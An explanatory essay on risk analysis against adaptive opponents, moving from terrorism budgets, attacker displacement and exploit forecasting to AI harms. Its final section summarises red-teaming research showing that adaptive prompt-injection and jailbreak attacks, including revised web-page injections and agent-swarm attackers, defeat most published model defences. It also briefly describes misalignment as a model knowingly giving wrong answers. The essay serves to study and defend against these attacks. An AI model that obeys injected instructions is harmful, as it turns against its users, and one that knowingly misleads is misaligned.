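The best way to divide a budget depends on whether the danger is random or deliberate. Boaz Golany, Edward Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved this problem in *Nature plays with dice* for cases where each dollar spent at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it has the most effect if the danger is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site if the danger is an attacker who chooses targets strategically. Both answers differ from the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its importance.

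In an invented example, the town of North would lose $100 million in a disaster and the town of South $90 million. The government has $10 million to spend on protection, and each $1 million cuts the loss by $4 million in North or $6 million in South. A storm is equally likely to hit either town, but an attacker hits whichever would lose more.

| Spending | Loss in North ($m) | Loss in South ($m) | Average loss from a storm ($m) | Loss from an attacker ($m) |
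| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All on South | 100 | 30 | 65 | 100 |
| $7m on North, $3m on South | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| In proportion to the original losses | 79 | 62 | 70 | 79 |

Spending everything on South is best against storms because money prevents more damage there, but the attacker will then strike North. The best plan against him makes the two towns equally unattractive targets. Sharing the money in proportion is second best against both storms and the attacker.

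A defender may not know which kind of opponent to expect. Xiaojun Shan and Jun Zhuang, at the University at Buffalo, modelled an attacker who might be one of two kinds. A strategist hits the target with the highest expected loss, while the other kind chooses targets with fixed probabilities, regardless of the defences. In the two towns, if *q* is the probability that the opponent is a strategist, spending everything on South gives an expected loss of 100*q* + 65(1 − *q*). The 7–3 split always gives 72, so it is better when *q* is above 0.2.

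Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, found a similar pattern using estimated property losses from terrorism in 47 US urban areas. Planning for a strategic attacker generally led to smaller losses, even when the attacker was considerably more likely to be non-strategic. Some of the model's assumptions favour this result, because its strategic attacker sees every defence and values the targets exactly as the government does. Actual spending was spread widely. New York accounted for 52 per cent of the estimated losses but received 7 per cent of the federal grants to the 47 areas in 2004.

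### The argument over toy examples

Barry Ezell and Andrew Collins, who had worked on the 2010 defence of attack probabilities, replied to Brown and Cox in the same issue of *Risk Analysis* with *Letter to the Editor* (2011). They objected that "simple toy examples" did not prove that the proposed methods would scale to real terrorism risk analysis. They also said that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations that Ezell and colleagues had already identified, and had overlooked the obvious fact that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know.

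In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered the first objection by saying that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is right if the claim is that the formula always ranks attacks correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of risk, and an indicator can be useful without always being right. Judging whether this one is useful would require knowing how often real attacks resemble the invented tables, and neither side offered data on that.

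The objection about scale was also raised against Brown and Cox's own remedies. A defence that works for two ports may not be practical for a country with thousands of targets, where no one can list everything an attacker might have learned. Brown and Cox answered that better risk analysis is "easy" and named several established techniques, including robust optimisation and investment hedging. They complained that nobody had shown that the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula works better than chance, but they didn't test their own techniques against real attacks either.

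Their answer about intelligence analysts was stronger. An analyst can consider what terrorists know only if he knows it too. If he has never heard of the elite attackers, he can still conclude that A is the more dangerous attack, however long he thinks about the terrorists' point of view.

The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone can forecast conflict. Brown and Cox cited psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political judgement as evidence that experts do slightly worse than random guessing at predicting what other nations and leaders will do. Ezell and Collins pointed to a crisis-warning system that had to reach 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision, built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of the system, whose developers had found that they could come close to those targets with a naive model that relied mostly on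 whether a conflict was already under way.

If a war begins once and ends once in 100 months, a forecaster who always predicts that next month will be like this month is wrong only twice, in the two months when a warning would have been useful. A forecast based on past events can therefore score very well against past data and still be no help to a defender who needs to know when an opponent is about to change course.

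### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Displacement is an attacker's move to another target or method after the defender protects the first. Its best-known test began in January 1973, when US airports started screening all passengers for weapons. Five months later, *Time* magazine's *Eureka Something Works* (1973) reported that hijackers had taken no domestic airliners since. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) examined the years from 1961 to 1976 and also found far fewer hijackings after screening began.

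Landes was counting hijackings, so he could not have seen hijackers turning to something else. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, counted several types of international terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988, and estimated the effects of six policies on all of them together. They combined two statistical methods. Vector autoregression predicts each type of attack from the recent numbers of every type, and intervention analysis adds a term for each policy. For the metal detectors alone, the equation for attacks of type *i* in quarter *t* looks roughly like this:

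attacksᵢ(t) = constantᵢ + effect of recent attacks of all types + cᵢ × D(t) + error

D is 0 before 1973 and 1 from then on, so cᵢ measures how much that type of attack rose or fell once the detectors were in place. If hijackers switched to kidnapping, *c* should be negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings.

Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell while assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, which describes Enders's work, reports that other complicated operations, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one.

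Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, later pooled this study with others. They searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations of counterterrorism measures that met their standards, five of which covered airport screening. These are the average changes in the number of attacks per period, which was usually a quarter:

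| Type of attack | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |

The last row is an average of separate estimates, some of which overlap, so it doesn't show that the total number of attacks barely changed. One study might count hostage-takings and another count attacks that killed people, and a kidnapping that ended in a death would be in both. If bombings and kidnappings each rose by about seven, the total went up. The figures also count the hijacking of a full airliner the same as the kidnapping of one diplomat, so they can't show whether the detectors saved lives. Lum and colleagues warned that their pooled numbers were only illustrative. Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the five screening studies, mostly from similar data.

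It is also hard to be sure that the detectors caused the changes. The figures compare the years before and after 1973, and other kinds of terrorism might have grown in the 1970s anyway. According to Landes, hijackings outside the United States also rose, from 19 in 1961–67 to 174 in 1968–72, then fell to 56 in 1973–76. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, agreed that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely, but found other influences. Fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Attempts also became more common after a cluster of successful hijackings, so the detectors may have prevented some attempts just by leaving would-be imitators fewer successes to copy.

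The evidence that hijackings fell is therefore stronger than the evidence about what replaced them. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works in crime prevention, rates airport screening "Promising" because it reduced hijackings. The same entry reports that other attacks rose and that screening had no significant effect overall.

### How often do attackers switch?

Some attackers adapt within minutes. In June 2016, security at Istanbul's main airport turned away attackers who were trying to enter the terminal. They came back with weapons and attacked anyway (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer*, *New York Times*, 2016). The checkpoint had kept them from boarding a plane, but it didn't stop them from attacking people near the checkpoint.

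The evidence on embassies is more mixed. In a paper for the Copenhagen Consensus, Sandler, Daniel Arce and Enders said that fortifying US embassies reduced assaults on them but led to more assassinations of diplomats. Lum and colleagues pooled the studies of embassy fortification and diplomatic protection and found no significant effect, with an average change of −0.45 attacks and an interval from −2.17 to 1.27. They saw no clear pattern in which kinds of attack rose and which fell.

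Several later studies found little or no displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found that tighter security in the United States after September 11 had not pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad. *Incorporating Ideas of Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, a University of Maryland thesis on animal-rights and environmental extremists, found no evidence that government action against them caused displacement. Simon Perry of the Hebrew University and his colleagues found that Israel's West Bank barrier reduced suicide bombings and other attacks with little apparent displacement, although in some places attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

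Protecting one target can also reduce attacks on others. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, the opposite of displacement. An attacker who can't tell exactly which targets are protected may also avoid some that aren't.

These cases may differ partly because the attackers wanted different things. Someone who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping an ambassador instead, but a group that wants its prisoners released can use an ambassador as a hostage about as well as a planeload of passengers. A count of hijackings combines both kinds of attacker, as Brown and Cox's table combines elite and ordinary ones. The detectors could have stopped the hijackers who wanted to reach Cuba while diverting those who wanted prisoners released to other attacks.

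Attackers' goals and their expectations of the defender can also change. Clauset and colleagues (2010) found that public support, competition between groups and the anticipation of countermeasures all affected Palestinian groups' choices of attack, and that these relationships often varied considerably over time. Even a good estimate of how many attackers switched after one defence may therefore be a poor guide to how many will switch after the next.

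## When is the record of past attacks a good guide?

An analyst can accept that attackers adapt and still set priorities by counting past attacks, as long as attackers have adapted too little to change which hazards do the most damage. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, make this case about terrorism, and think the United States has spent far too much on preventing it.

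### Terrorism and bathtubs

Mueller and Stewart start by putting terrorism in the same table as other things that kill people. These are some of the US figures from *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018):

| Hazard | Period | Deaths per year | Annual risk of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic accidents | 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Homicide | 2014 | 15,809 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
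| Terrorism | 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9,800,000 |
| Terrorism | 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39,000,000 |

People tend to do little about hazards with an annual risk of around one in a million or less, such as bathtubs.

The two rows for terrorism differ by a factor of ten because only the longer period includes September 11, 2001. That year accounts for 2,982 of the 3,463 deaths, or 86 per cent, and its toll was more than 280 times the average for the other 46 years. An average of numbers like these depends mostly on whether the period includes the worst year. Mueller and Stewart answer that deaths from tornadoes also vary from year to year, and analysts still study tornadoes sensibly, but those deaths vary only by up to twentyfold.

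Critics also object that the death toll is low because the defences work. In reply, Mueller and Stewart count 124 Islamist plots in the United States from September 11 to the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 of them in some form, and ten of those killed people, about six a year on average. The authorities stopped the other 97. Mueller and Stewart think the toll would have risen only to 12 or perhaps 18 a year if those plots had gone ahead, because most of the people involved were inept.

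Some would-be terrorists may have given up before forming a plot, and the record would miss them. Mueller and Stewart use displacement to defend the record. Guards may keep a terrorist away from airliners and army bases, but malls, trains and crowds are easy to attack, so if there were many determined terrorists, they would be attacking those. This is a good argument about people who would accept almost any target, but it doesn't cover a group spending years trying to get a weapon that could kill 100,000 people.

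### How many attacks would justify the spending?

A table of deaths doesn't show whether a defence is worth its price. For that, Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, use a formula close to the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula:

Benefit = (probability of a successful attack) × (losses from the attack) × (reduction in risk)

Homeland security analysts could not agree on the first term, and break-even analysis avoids estimating it. Instead, the analyst calculates how often attacks would have to occur for the defence's benefit to equal its cost.

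By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic homeland security than in 2001, after inflation. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 per cent. They put the loss from a small attack, such as the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010, at $100 million, which they considered high. The sum is then:

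$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

The extra spending was worth its cost only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out more than four such attacks every day. The 45 per cent is a guess, but a better one wouldn't justify the spending. Even if the money had prevented every attack, it would have had to prevent 750 a year to be worth its cost.

The size of the attack matters much more:

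| Attack | Loss | Attacks needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car bomb in Times Square | $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 5 every 6 years |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 1 every 30 years |

A rare catastrophe, as in the last row, might overturn the whole argument. Mueller and Stewart reply that an improbable event does not become probable because it has happened once. They add that anyone who expects a nuclear attack this often should pay for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism rather than tens of billions of dollars of general protection.

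That is good advice about where to spend the next dollar, but it doesn't settle how much to spend in total, because the same budget protects against attacks of every size. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that without the extra spending there would be one attack like London's each year, a 10 per cent chance of another September 11 and a 0.5 per cent chance of a nuclear attack. The expected loss is $5 billion + $20 billion + $25 billion, or $50 billion a year. Preventing 45 per cent of it saves $22.5 billion, less than a third of what the spending costs. If the chance of a nuclear attack is 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to $175 billion and the spending saves $79 billion, slightly more than it costs. Whether the spending is worthwhile therefore depends on the probability of a kind of attack that has never happened.

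Insurers have their own money at stake, so Mueller and Stewart also looked at what they charge. In 2009 the median premium for covering a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the chance of losing the property below one in 30,000. However, the US government had agreed to cover part of the losses from a very large attack, so the premium leaves out some of the catastrophic risk in dispute.

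### Estimating the chance of another September 11

Past attacks can also provide evidence about attacks larger than nearly all of them. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used smaller attacks to estimate how likely an attack the size of September 11 had been. They took 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people by the count they used. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombs that killed about 500 people in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

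Their method relies on a pattern in the death tolls. Among attacks that killed at least ten people, each doubling of the toll makes attacks about 2.6 times rarer. Attacks that kill at least 20 are 2.6 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, attacks that kill at least 40 are 2.6 times rarer again, and so on. Statisticians call this kind of pattern a power law. Extending it to 2,749 deaths gives each deadly attack about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being that large. There were 13,274 attacks, so the chance of at least one is:

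1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

To find out how much this depended on which attacks happened to occur, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 new lists at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and fitted the curve to each. They also let the starting point of the curve vary, and tried two other curves that fit the data about as well:

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
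| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 29.9% | 20.3–40.5% |
| Power law, starting point varies | 34.7% | 18.2–66.9% |
| Stretched exponential | 18.7% | 11.5–27.2% |
| Log-normal | 11.2% | 6.3–17.2% |

The paper's headline range of 11 to 35 per cent covers only the best estimates, and the intervals around them run from 6 to 67 per cent. The curves differ mainly on rare sizes of attack, so the data can't show which is right. In their *Rejoinder* (2013) to commentators, Clauset and Woodard gave some priority to the power law because it was the only curve with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it.

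Even 6 per cent is high enough to show that September 11 was not an outlier. The calculation gave similar results using only attacks up to 1998, so an analyst could have made roughly this estimate before the attack. Parnell and colleagues had feared that multiplying experts' small probabilities would lead analysts to dismiss an attack like September 11. Analysts could have seen from the sizes of past attacks that one that large was quite possible, but not where it would happen or that the weapon would be an airliner.

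The estimate assumes that death tolls are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change over time. Clauset and Woodard call this second assumption, stationarity, a strong one. The estimate reflects past prevention efforts only through their effect on which attacks took place. Gentry White, a statistician at Queensland University of Technology, showed in his *Discussion* (2013) of the paper how such an assumption can fail. Nobody had assassinated a US president by 1864, so a forecaster relying on history would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 relying on those 40 years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but only one more president was assassinated.

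Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance was 19 to 46 per cent, depending on the curve. With 400 attacks a year it was 4 to 12 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. No attack that large occurred. The middle forecast had made this the more likely outcome, so it is only weak evidence for or against the method.

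### How the warnings turned out

Some people gave much higher probabilities by reasoning from what terrorists wanted and might soon be able to do. In December 2008, a US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned in *World at Risk* that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not somewhere by the end of 2013.

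By that date no terrorist had caused mass casualties with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, which was the kind of attack the commission had warned about. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, but that was an attack in a civil war, and Western governments blamed the Syrian army. In the United States a man mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and others, but killed no one. Prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, but US criminal law applies that term to ordinary bombs.

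One miss is weak evidence against a forecast of slightly over 50 per cent, since a forecaster who is right about the odds will still miss nearly half the time. The "unless" makes this forecast even harder to score, because its defenders can say that the world did act. In January 2010, however, the commission itself gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack.

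Other forecasts were easier to test. Mueller and Stewart cite the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who judged in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was more likely than not. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin estimated a 20 per cent chance per year of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city, by terrorists or anyone else. At that rate, the chance of at least one explosion over the eleven years to 2018 would be 91 per cent.

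If Garwin had been right, the chance of eleven years without an explosion was only 9 per cent. If the true risk was 0.5 per cent a year, the chance was 95 per cent. The quiet years are therefore good evidence that Garwin's figure was too high. But if the true risk was 3 per cent a year, the chance was still 72 per cent, so the record does little to show whether the risk was 3 per cent or 0.5 per cent. That difference matters in the invented budget above, where the spending pays for itself at 3 per cent but wastes most of the money at 0.5 per cent.

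A collection of failed warnings also leaves out the ones that came true. In 1999 another US commission, led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that Americans would probably die in attacks on American soil, possibly in large numbers.

### Why most possible cyberattacks never happen

Computer security teams use counts of past attacks every day to decide what to fix, even though attackers can study a defence from anywhere in the world and change their methods in an afternoon.

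In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley helped to explain why relying on the record of past attacks can work. They asked why most internet users come to little harm despite poor security. In the usual threat model, one attacker targets one user and generally finds a way in. But a criminal on the internet faces millions of users and can't tell in advance which are worth attacking. He needs an attack that is profitable on average across everyone he tries it on, and most feasible attacks are not.

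Suppose one bank customer in 100 uses their dog's name as a password, finding out the name takes $10 worth of work, and breaking into an account yields $500. The attack would succeed against all of those customers, but the average return would be $500 ÷ 100, or $5 per customer tried. A criminal would lose an average of $5 per attempt, so he would do something else. An expert's list of ways into a bank account would include this attack, but it would correctly rank near the bottom in a count of thefts.

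The argument does not apply to a spy who wants the files of one ministry and will pay any price for them. It also depends on what attacks cost now. If software could find the dogs' names for ten cents each, the same attack would return 50 times its cost, and years of records showing no such thefts would be useless for predicting future ones.

### Forecasting the next 30 days

A large company may have thousands of known flaws in its software and can't repair them all in a month. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses records of past attacks to estimate, for every published flaw, the probability that someone will use it in a real attack within the next 30 days.

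*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that compares past flaws that attackers exploited with those they ignored. Some of its evidence comes from network sensors and from honeypots, decoy computers that record attempts to break in. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the model also takes into account the vendor, the flaw's age, online discussion of it and whether anyone has published working attack code. The model's scores change daily, and its developers retrain it regularly.

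In *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025), Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security, which trains the model, explains two ways to judge such a ranking. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a company would have repaired by following the ranking. Efficiency is the share of repaired flaws that attackers exploited. If a company repairs 50 of its 1,000 flaws, including 20 of the 25 that attackers will exploit, its coverage is 80 per cent and its efficiency is 40 per cent.

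The older approach is to repair every flaw above a certain severity, which measures how bad a flaw is in itself. A common version of this rule would require a company to repair more than half of all published flaws, though attackers use only a small fraction of them, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026). Empirical Security released version 5 of EPSS in June 2026. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 4, compared with 0.514 for version 4.

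Empirical Security calculated those figures itself, and *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* notes that outsiders can't see the model or its data. But outsiders can download the scores and compare them with later attacks, as *Ties at the Top* (2026) does using a US government list of exploited flaws. Neither side in the homeland security dispute could test its probabilities this way.

EPSS doesn't account for the consequences of an attack. A flaw gets the same score in a forgotten test machine as in a payroll system, so the company has to estimate the possible loss itself.

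### What AI did to the window in 2026

Google researchers counted 5,045 published software flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The number doubled largely because AI systems became good at finding flaws. The researchers also counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Most of this increase came from attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public. The researchers thought attackers might be using AI to locate flaws by comparing software before and after a repair.

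The security company VulnCheck keeps a broader list. Its figures, which Garrity (2026) gives in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, are more reassuring in some ways:

| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 | about 200 |
| Share of exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 29% | 23% |

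The median fell by a third, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month hardly changed. Part of the fall could reflect the large number of new flaws, which lowers the average age of known flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concluded that the evidence so far did not justify the alarm, but warned that exploitation is often discovered long after a flaw is published.

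Another security company, Rapid7 (2026), reported that the median time from publication to inclusion on the US government's list had dropped from 8.5 days to 5. That list is much shorter than VulnCheck's, which helps explain the gap between 5 days and 80. As *Ties at the Top* points out, a listing date also doesn't show when the attacks began.

A 30-day forecast is still useful if attackers exploit a flaw on the twentieth day, but much less so if they exploit it on the second and the company installs repairs once a month. EPSS scores only published flaws, so it gives no warning about the 23 per cent of exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication. That share may grow. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays a developer's account of using his own AI agents to find an unpublished flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about.

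AI may also weaken the clues that EPSS relies on. Published attack code is a less useful warning sign when attackers can have an AI system write their own instead of having to copy it. EPSS can learn this from new attacks, but only after they happen. Its good results in May came before the monthly number of published flaws passed 10,000, so they don't show how well it performed over the summer.

### What the count needs

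EPSS works as well as it does partly because there are so many attackers. If one gang drops a method, others keep using it, so total use of the method changes slowly even though each gang is unpredictable. This holds only while the gangs change methods independently. An AI tool that they all start using in the same month could break this pattern by changing their methods all at once.

A defender can notice such a shift when events are frequent. In 2025 Jacobs had evidence of about 12,000 flaws being exploited every month. If those were independent, chance alone would move the monthly total by about 1 per cent, so a 5 per cent rise would stand out within a month. By contrast, the United States had ten fatal Islamist attacks in about 16 years. If the rate doubled, a defender might see four in the next three years, but the chance of seeing at least that many at the old rate would be about one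 in eight. A terrorist campaign could therefore be well under way before a defender could tell from the count that the rate had risen.

The forecast also has to be short, and the defender has to revise it quickly. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* gives a formula for stretching a 30-day score to a year:

P(365 days) = 1 − (1 − P(30 days))^(365/30)

If a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of being exploited each month, it has a 46 per cent chance of being exploited within a year. If an attacker publishes a working tool in March, that yearly figure is wrong for the remaining nine months. The 30-day score is wrong only until an update accounts for the tool, and a company that installs patches the same week can benefit from the correction.

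Finally, the defender must be able to survive being wrong. A bank that misses a new kind of fraud can refund the victims and add the fraud to next month's count, but a small company that goes bankrupt after one data theft can't correct its mistake.

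## Which harms from AI involve an opponent who adapts?

The hypothetical company's billing errors and the theft it fears would both come from the same AI agent, but only the thief would adapt to the company's defenses. How much of the terrorism dispute applies to AI depends on how many AI harms involve an opponent who adapts in this way.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort AI harms by what drives them, because different causes need different remedies. They describe four areas:

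- Mistakes, in which the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might not know that a line needs maintenance, and burn it out.
- Misuse, in which a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, for example by attacking infrastructure.
- Misalignment, in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give a convincing answer that it knows is wrong.
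- Structural risks, which come from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact. Changing one person or one system would not have prevented the harm.

The areas overlap and don't cover everything. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of them, since the attacker is an outsider and the user is usually the victim. It is closest to misuse, because in both cases a person wants the system to do something it shouldn't and can try another way if the first attempt fails.

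### Mistakes

A billing mistake involves no opponent looking for gaps in the bill checker. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, can greatly reduce mistakes because there is no adversary. Past counts of such mistakes are a good guide to future ones as long as the system and its use stay the same.

The mix of errors an AI model makes often changes from one version to the next. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found the model more accurate than Opus 4.8 but slightly more likely to make up facts. It was also less reckless, but ignored explicit constraints about as often. A company that switched from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would therefore have to start its count of errors again. Even so, a company with about 25 wrong bills a month would soon notice if the new model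 were much worse.

People respond to defences against mistakes too, though not as opponents. For example, staff may check fewer bills by hand once software checks them. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages users to try again. A user who rewords a refused request is therefore not necessarily an attacker.

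### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Misuse and prompt injection involve a human opponent. Researchers can find out how much the opponent's ability to adapt matters by testing the same defence in two ways. In a fixed test, they use a list of attacks written without reference to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the system responded, revises the attack and tries again, until an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. The attacker can be a person or another AI model.

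In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Some of the defences were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. The original papers had mostly reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, the attack success rate was 2 per cent in a fixed test and 96 per cent in an adaptive one.

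Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers, but they could still succeed without that knowledge. Against a defence called MELON, automated attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time without it and 95 per cent with it. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded in 69 per cent, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

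These results come from an attacker with plenty of computing power, because Nasr and colleagues were testing whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be to defeat. The results also depend on the attacker's quality. PIGuard, a program that screens text for injections, failed against 71 per cent of their adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used a different set-up and an attacker designed to need little computing power, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but failed against 28 per cent of adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with some of the best results on fixed tests let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive attacks.

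In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started mostly from prompt injections they had found on live websites. They gave seven models 1,024 browsing tasks, each with an injection on the page. If the injection failed, other AI models revised it, for up to 64 attempts in total.

| Model | Success of original injection | Success after revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
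| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |

Tests that use only the original injections misstate the size of the risk and rank the models in the wrong order. A company that relied on them would choose Kimi K2 over Sonnet 5, although Kimi K2 was about three times as vulnerable to an attacker who could revise the injections.

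Part of the increase may come from persistence rather than skill, because the original injection had only one try. Many of the successful attacks also only changed the model's answer. When the attacker tried to change something in the system, such as a file, he succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 7.9 per cent of tasks.

Anthropic's tests show a similar reversal. On a fixed list of 1,130 attacks from a public contest, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.6 per cent chance of success against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent against Sonnet 5. When professional red-teamers attacked the models in a web browser, without the usual safeguards, 29.7 per cent of attempts worked against Mythos 5 but only 0.9 per cent against Sonnet 5. The two tests used different scenarios, so the reversal may have as much to do with browsers as with adaptation. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, no attempt against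 either model succeeded.

### What the contests measured

Public contests let far more people attempt attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. On average, attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time when contestants addressed the agent directly and 27.1 per cent of the time when they hid instructions in material the agent read.

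A later contest covered only hidden instructions and required contestants to keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

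Dziemian and colleagues warn that these rates are not estimates of how often real attacks happen. Contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But at a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, someone who tries 200 times will succeed once on average.

But an attacker can't always get through by trying more often. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic found that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a computer screen without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was only 78.6 per cent, although ten attempts would have brought it to 86 per cent if each had the same independent chance. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others. The same model did far better as an email assistant in an informal public challenge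 that Willison (2026) describes, where nobody got it to reveal a secret in 6,000 attempts.

### Stronger attackers

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the attacks contestants found succeed less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether the problem was solved, they built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and have up to 320 attempts between them.

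They tested it on 100 scenarios. Of the seven models they attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios, and none of the others resisted in more than ten.

The results depended on which model ran the attack. With a limit of 150 attempts, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from older Gemini models in all 100 scenarios, but resisted attacks from another copy of itself in only 87. An unchanged defence can therefore become less effective when attackers get a better model.

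The test does not measure the danger to someone using Gemini, because Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google runs outside the model, and the attacker only had to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request.

Defences outside the model have held up better, perhaps because an attacker can't persuade ordinary code to make an exception. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that didn't fail used ordinary code to check each reply before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

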